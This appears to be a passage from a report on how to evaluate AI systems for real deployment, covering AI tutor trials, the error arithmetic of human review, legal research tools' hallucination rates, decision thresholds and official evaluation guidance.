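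The Sierra Leone trial comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google had an outside company write and run the mathematics tests, which reduces the risk of bias from testing its own product. The 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Teachers set each lesson's goals, put the students in pairs with Gemini and then led a class discussion. Of Gemini's messages, 76.4% contained guiding questions and 2.1% contained direct solutions.

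In this trial, students who used a capable tutor did get better test results. But Gemini was introduced along with tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson structure, and the trial can't separate their effects. Google itself says the teachers' contribution was just as essential. The effect also rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial skill, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. For a school that wants to help its weakest students, that figure is more relevant than the average.

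Students in Tennessee made little use of an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, assigned whole school grades to practise on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints and withholds answers. While 96% of students sent it at least one message, the median student sent none on two thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

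The gains were about what other studies would predict for Khan Academy without AI, so the practice problems may account for all of them. Oreopoulos and Low had no group that used the website without the tutor, so they can't rule out a small contribution from the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way. A test of the tutor's explanations would not have revealed this problem. Khan Academy has since redesigned the product so that the tutor starts automatically.

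At the university, students may have used the AI in place of other work. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared courses with and without an assistant that could draw on the instructor's materials. The university wanted the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses they were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (P < 0.10). Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

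GPT-4o, the model behind the assistant, solved 95% of the original GSM8K problems in the study that changed the problems' names and numbers. The university could not have predicted the fall in grades from that score. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. Their recorded participation in online course activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD. If those activities counted towards the grade, missing them would have lowered it directly, so the fall in grades may overstate the loss in learning.

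*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. It found a gain of 0.32 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The instructors had designed the AI activities for their own classes. Together with the Sierra Leone result, this makes it plausible that tutors work better when a teacher builds them into the course. But the trials also differ in students, subjects, models and outcomes, so teacher involvement is only one possible explanation.

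### The case for testing the system alone

Trials with people are slow and expensive. At $150 an hour and two hours per task, Becker and colleagues' 246 tasks cost about $74,000 in pay alone. Hong and colleagues' participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, repeat it under identical conditions and use it to compare dozens of models, but a school could not try dozens of AI tutors on its pupils.

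Trial results also lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Google updated Gemini while the trial in Sierra Leone was running. A buyer who waited for trial results before choosing a product would always be choosing among old versions.

Testing the system alone also makes failures easier to explain. If patients make poor decisions with a chatbot, the cause could be bad advice or a misunderstanding of good advice. Testing the chatbot on full descriptions helps to tell which. Such tests are also a sensible first screen, because there is little reason to test a medical chatbot with patients if it gives bad advice even when a doctor describes the case.

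These are good reasons to test the system first, but a trial is still needed. How quickly a trial goes out of date depends on what went wrong in it. A more accurate model might have helped Hong and colleagues' participants, who often got wrong answers on one of the tasks. It would have done little for the Tennessee pupils who never asked a question. At the university, better solutions might even have given students more reason to skip the work.

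Researchers can also design trials that keep up with new models. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI tutors to the running trial as they become available. The contract firm could similarly send a random share of its contracts to the clerk without the product's answer, and keep doing so after every update.

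### The arithmetic of human review

The earlier calculations for the contract firm assumed that the clerk never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In practice, a reviewer will sometimes spoil a correct output. If the system errs in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the correct outputs, the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

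Suppose that the product errs in 10% of cases, and that the clerk catches 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct answers:

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 5.8%

Out of 2,000 contracts, the product gets 200 wrong. The clerk corrects 120 of those but changes 36 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 116 wrong entries, or 5.8%. That is lower than the error rate of the product alone (10%) or the clerk alone (8% in the earlier example), but far above the firm's limit of 0.5%. Even if the clerk caught every error the product made, the 36 wrong changes would still leave 1.8% of the entries wrong.

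The clerk may become less attentive after months of mostly correct answers. Mondal and Bhardwaj also cite older research in which people's skills declined after a machine took over the work. The catch rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much attention matters.

| Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 2% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 9.8% |
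| 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

If the catch rate falls below 38%, the firm would do better to have the clerk read the contracts without the product. Below 18%, the firm would have fewer errors if it accepted every answer unread. As the last row shows, a less attentive clerk may change fewer answers overall, including correct ones, which partly offsets the loss.

Review can also become harmful because the product improves. With the original catch and spoil rates, it reduces errors only if the product errs in more than

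s / (c + s) = 0.02 / 0.62 = 3.2%

of cases. If a new version errs in only 2%, the same clerk raises the error rate to about 2.8%. In the firm's earlier trial, the product got 30% of amended contracts wrong and 4% of the others. Review would cut the first figure to 13.4% but the second only to 3.5%, so the clerk's time is much better spent on the amended contracts.

The firm can measure the catch rate by mixing known wrong answers into the clerk's ordinary work and removing any the clerk misses before they reach the calendar. If the clerk catches 30 of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%, which means a remaining error rate between 7.2% and 4.6%. The planted errors should resemble the product's real ones and be about as rare, because a clerk who finds a mistake on every page will start looking harder. The firm should repeat the check every few months, because a catch rate from the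 first week is weak evidence of how attentive the clerk will be a year later.

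## Assembling the argument and making the decision

The contract firm combines the product's error rate, which one study measured on real contracts, with the clerk's catch rate, which another study measured on planted errors. Both rates may be accurate, but the combined figure will be wrong if the planted errors are easier to spot than the product's own.

Reynolds draws from this the general principle that two steps can each be well supported while the argument that combines them is not. Kane holds that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links connect. Reynolds accepts that Kane's method allows for checking whether they do. This check is especially important for AI because different organisations usually run the studies, and someone else later combines them into an argument.

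### Checking each join

A join is the point where one study's conclusion becomes the next study's starting point. Reynolds compares the two sides of a join on the five fields that describe any evaluation.

| Field | What has to match | A mismatch in legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system or workflow | A language model on one side, and on the other a product that searches a database and has a lawyer review its drafts |
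| Population | The cases and how they were chosen | Short, self-contained questions; open requests with disputed authorities |
| Conditions | Prompts, tools, data and instructions | Different databases or review instructions |
| Outcome | The quantity measured | Right answers on a test; defects in a finished memo |
| Period | Dates and versions | A version tested in March; the next six months of work |

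If a field differs between the test and the intended use, the tester needs either a study that connects the two or evidence that the difference is harmless. Putting both outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the difference, because a gain of 0.10 in test accuracy need not mean 0.10 fewer defects per memo.

Reynolds gives an invented example in which neither of two correct results reveals a serious fault in a legal research product. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant text. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in the product's drafts. But the product's search misses a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, in 20% of requests. The test never required a search, and the lawyers were checking only for citations that don't exist. A fifth of the memos could therefore be defective, whereas multiplying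 the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of missed citations would suggest only 0.1%.

#### When the fields match and the prediction still fails

Suppose one study measures how often each system's drafts contain defects, and another measures how often reviewers catch the defects in those drafts. All five fields match. In this invented case, reviewers catch 98% of made-up citations but only 40% of omitted authorities. System A scores higher on the benchmark and writes better drafts than system B.

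| Per 100 memos | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an omitted authority | 8 | 3 |
| Drafts with a made-up citation | 2 | 27 |
| Final defects predicted from the average catch rate of 82% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Actual final defects | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The average catch rate predicts that A's final memos will be better, but they are worse, because A's remaining errors are the kind that reviewers miss. Reynolds expresses the problem as a formula. If B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo,

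P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum covers every possible state d of the draft. The review study provides only P(Z | D), the chance of a final defect given the draft. Using it in the formula is safe if the benchmark score says nothing more about the success of review once the state of the draft is known. Comparing the descriptions of the two studies won't reveal whether that is true. Somebody has to know which errors each system makes and which ones reviewers miss.

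*Measurement Without Validity* also multiplies the shares of valid signal kept at each stage of an evaluation. If an evaluation loses 30% of its valid signal when somebody generates the tasks, 20% when a model simulates the users and 25% in grading, the paper calculates that at most 42% is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). It presents this as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. The calculation is a useful warning that losses accumulate, but the 42% figure assumes the losses are independent. The share left could range from 25%, if the losses never overlapped, to 70%, if they all fell on the same items.

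### Studies that connect, agree or replace each other

"Benchmark plus local validation" can describe three different relationships between studies.

Studies connect when the conclusion of one is a premise of the next. To connect a benchmark to its own work, a law firm would have to run several products on the same requests and check whether those with higher benchmark scores produced fewer defects. Testing one product can't show this, even with 400 requests, because its benchmark score is the same for every request.

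Studies can also support the same claim independently. An expert assessment and a benchmark might both suggest that a model reasons well about law. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both used the same source material, and it doesn't show how the model will behave at work. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed to measure prejudice in people. The scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. Yet for both traits, models that scored higher on the questionnaire tended to show less of the trait in matching practical tasks.

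A local study can also make the benchmark unnecessary. If the law firm measures defects in its own reviewed memos, it can judge the product without knowing whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that a claim needs stronger justification when the conceptual gap between it and the measurement is wider, and here the gap is narrow. If the firm's conclusion would still stand had the benchmark never existed, the local result hasn't validated the benchmark, though the benchmark may still have helped the firm decide which products to try.

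### A full case: AI tools for legal research

#### What the vendors claimed

In 2023 and 2024, the main American legal publishers began selling research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation. These tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

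*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that vendors of legal AI tools had published no evidence for their claims about hallucination. The vendors had inferred what the tools would say from how they built them. They had also changed the meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis's claim is true if each link leads to a real document, but a lawyer needs the document to support the statement. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

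#### What an outside test found

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly before running them, so that they could not pick queries after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question or gave no citation for a key statement.

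| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI appears as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the hallucination column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

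These results refute the claim that the tools didn't hallucinate. With 202 queries, the 95% interval around 17% runs from about 12% to 23%. A second expert rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. This kappa is slightly below the 0.80 that *Measurement Without Validity* proposes for scores used to decide on a deployment, but that much disagreement is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 17% and zero. Trick questions don't explain the hallucinations either, because accuracy was highest on the queries with a false premise.

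The figures don't estimate the error rate at any particular law firm, because the researchers chose the mix of queries and a firm's mix would differ. They also ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by the time they published. The study is still useful to a buyer because it identifies errors worth testing for. For instance, Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which it has no power to do.

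#### What a law firm could find out for itself

Reynolds continues the case with a hypothetical study by the group of Ontario employment lawyers, who want a tool to draft one-page research memos. The results are invented, but the design shows what evidence the lawyers would need.

The firm first settles on one version of every part of the product, from the model and the database index to the instructions for the reviewing lawyer. It then takes 200 later requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee is due, each from a different client's file. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The product drafts every memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results. A different lawyer reviews each of the two drafts.

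A memo is defective if a citation matches no real source, a cited passage doesn't support its statement, or a required authority is missing. The firm accepts a use if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective and no reviewed memo contains a citation that matches no real source. It rejects a use if such a citation remains or if it can be 95% confident that more than 3% of reviewed memos are defective. Any other result is unresolved.

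| Request type and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final rate | Dead citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Rejected |
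| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Rejected |

Under normal search conditions, review cut the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses but by only 65% for notice periods. If the firm had pooled the results, it would have found 19 defective memos in 400 (4.75%) and might have rejected the use for termination clauses, which works.

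A small difference in results can change a verdict. One more defective memo in the first row would have changed "supported" to "unresolved". The bounds also assume that cases are independent, but Reynolds notes that a real study would have to allow for the same lawyers reviewing many memos.

#### The argument on one page

Freiesleben and Zezulka end their method by narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. Here is the result for the whole case, with Reynolds's invented figures standing in for the firm's own:

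| Step | Evidence | Gap | Narrowed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool searches a trusted database, so its answers are reliable. | Hallucinations in 17–33% of answers in 2024 | Newer versions not tested | Retrieval alone is no evidence of reliability. |
| The model's score holds for new questions of the same kind. | The developer's test on unseen questions | Contamination and scoring need checking | The score may hold for questions that supply the text. |
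| A higher score means fewer defects in the firm's drafts. | None | Only one product tested | Unknown, but the firm doesn't need it. |
| Reviewed memos on termination clauses are good enough. | 1 defect in 200 | Misleading search results unresolved | Supported for this product, office and review procedure. |
| Reviewed memos on notice periods are good enough. | 18 defects in 200 | None that would rescue the claim | Rejected. |
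| The results will hold after an update. | None | No later version tested | Unknown until the firm tests again. |

The firm can therefore consider using the product to draft memos on termination clauses, as long as a lawyer checks every line and no component changes. This use is narrower than the firm's original claim, which was about legal research in general. A tester could misuse this procedure by narrowing a failing claim until it passes. Reynolds recommends writing down any fallback claims before seeing the results, but acknowledges that this only reduces the problem.

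### From the evidence to a decision

Evidence can show how often memos are defective, but the firm has to decide how many defects it can accept. The firm chose the 3% limit and the 95% confidence level itself rather than taking them from a benchmark. It also chose to ban dead citations, which means that good work elsewhere cannot make up for even one.

#### What a clean record proves

Seeing no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

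(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After 300 cases without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For the 200 termination memos without a dead citation, it is about 1.5%, which would allow dead citations in up to 30 of 2,000 memos.

Related cases again provide less evidence than independent ones, as with several questions on one contract. If the 300 memos came from 60 client files, and the memos in each file were either all right or all wrong, the limit would rise to almost 5%.

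A good product can also fail a small study. With 200 cases, the firm's 3% limit allows at most one defect, and a product with a true defect rate of 1% would pass only about 40% of the time. With 400 cases, the firm could allow up to six defects, and the same product would pass about 89% of the time. The firm should do this calculation before the study, because "unresolved" may otherwise be the most likely result for a product it would be happy to use.

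#### Adding the costs

Reynolds compares four policies: no AI, AI that only suggests searches, AI-written drafts with line-by-line review, and AI-written drafts with a lighter check. The figures below are assumptions, including the $4 a minute for a lawyer's time.

| Policy | Minutes per memo | Defect rate | Cost per memo if a defect costs $2,000 | Cost per memo if a defect costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
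| No AI | 120 | 1% | $500 | $680 |
| Search suggestions | 100 | 1% | $420 | $600 |
| Draft, line-by-line review | 70 | 0.5% | $290 | $380 |
| Draft, lighter check | 40 | 4% | $240 | $960 |

The lighter check is cheapest when defects cost $2,000 and by far the most expensive when they cost $20,000. The firm's 3% limit rules it out in both cases. Such a limit makes sense if part of the harm falls on clients, because the firm's own costs would not include that part.

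Uncertainty can change the choice too. The 0.5% defect rate for line-by-line review comes from one defect in 200. If the rate were 2.35%, the top of the range, and a defect cost $20,000, that policy would cost $750 per memo, more than using no AI would. The comparison also needs a measured defect rate for lawyers working without the product, which Reynolds's study doesn't provide.

The full study is expensive, so Reynolds suggests that a firm with less money could check a modest sample of closed files, run the product alongside normal work without using its answers, and keep a log of incidents. This evidence would justify only a narrower, conditional use.

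### Which evidence developers and buyers can supply

Only the developer can say exactly which version it tested, which items it kept out of training and what has changed since. It can also release the prompts, settings, known failures and the result for each item. The buyer knows which requests it receives, how its staff review the answers and whether a mistake reaches a client. An independent evaluator can help with both kinds of evidence, but needs access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the researchers had released their first results.

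Results for each item matter because a total score can hide information a buyer needs. Reynolds cites data from *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median of 32 comparisons, a model's overall score moved by 0.68 percentage points, while its scores on individual items moved by an average of 6.78 points, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Stable results can also hide a serious problem. A model that fails the same ten questions with and without the added text is a poor choice for a buyer whose work resembles those questions.

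Developers can't foresee every buyer's setting. Reynolds concludes that this narrows what they can legitimately claim, and that they remain responsible for the uses they advertise. If nobody can observe an outcome, such as harm to clients, nobody can support a claim about it.

### What official texts ask for

Few official texts tell a buyer how to judge a product for its own work, and most of those that come close are voluntary.

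The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, evaluations should have internal validity, meaning that results are scientifically sound within the test environment, and external validity, meaning that results are a good enough proxy for the model's behaviour outside it. Developers can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. These evaluations concern large-scale dangers, so even a developer that follows the code closely may have no evidence about how well its model handles legal memos.

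The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and intended for developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* reports that NIST asks evaluators to state the intended use and the construct, and to say whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or as a proxy. NIST also acknowledges that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". As of early December 2026, NIST's list of updates showed no final version.

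A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to what a buyer needs because it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). By contrast, guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies, does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and still draw an unsupported conclusion from the score.

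In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to define the model's "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The evidence required then depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model used alone to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a risky drug needs much stronger evidence than one used alongside a doctor's assessment. FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, although the drug laws behind it do. A law firm could choose to use the same approach.

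### When to check again

An approval applies to the product and work the firm tested. Reynolds recommends deciding in advance which changes will reopen the question, then repeating only the parts a change affects.

- **A new model version** requires new drafts and a new check of the reviewers, because the errors may be harder to spot. The firm can reuse its requests and scoring rules, but must update the lists of authorities if the law has changed.
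- **A new tool or database** can change which cases the product finds, even if the model is the same. The firm should repeat the tests for omitted authorities and misleading search results.
- **New users** may phrase requests differently or miss different errors. Results from one office don't automatically apply to another.
- **A changed mix of cases** means reweighting the separate results, as with the amended contracts, and testing any new kind of case.

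If the vendor updates the product without notice and won't let customers stay on a tested version, the firm can't tell when its evidence no longer applies. The firm may have to limit the product to work where mistakes do little harm.

Some changes go unannounced, so the firm also needs to monitor results. NIST's AI 800-4 report (2026) says monitoring after deployment is necessary to confirm that a system works as expected and to detect drift, but adds that validated methods for it are only beginning to appear. Suppose the law firm audits 100 randomly chosen memos every quarter and investigates if it finds three or more defects. With a true defect rate of 0.5%, the audit would raise a false alarm in only about 1.4% of quarters. But if the rate rose to 3%, a single audit would detect the problem only about 58% of the time. The firm should therefore also investigate individual incidents, especially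 any dead citation that reaches a client, without waiting for the next audit.
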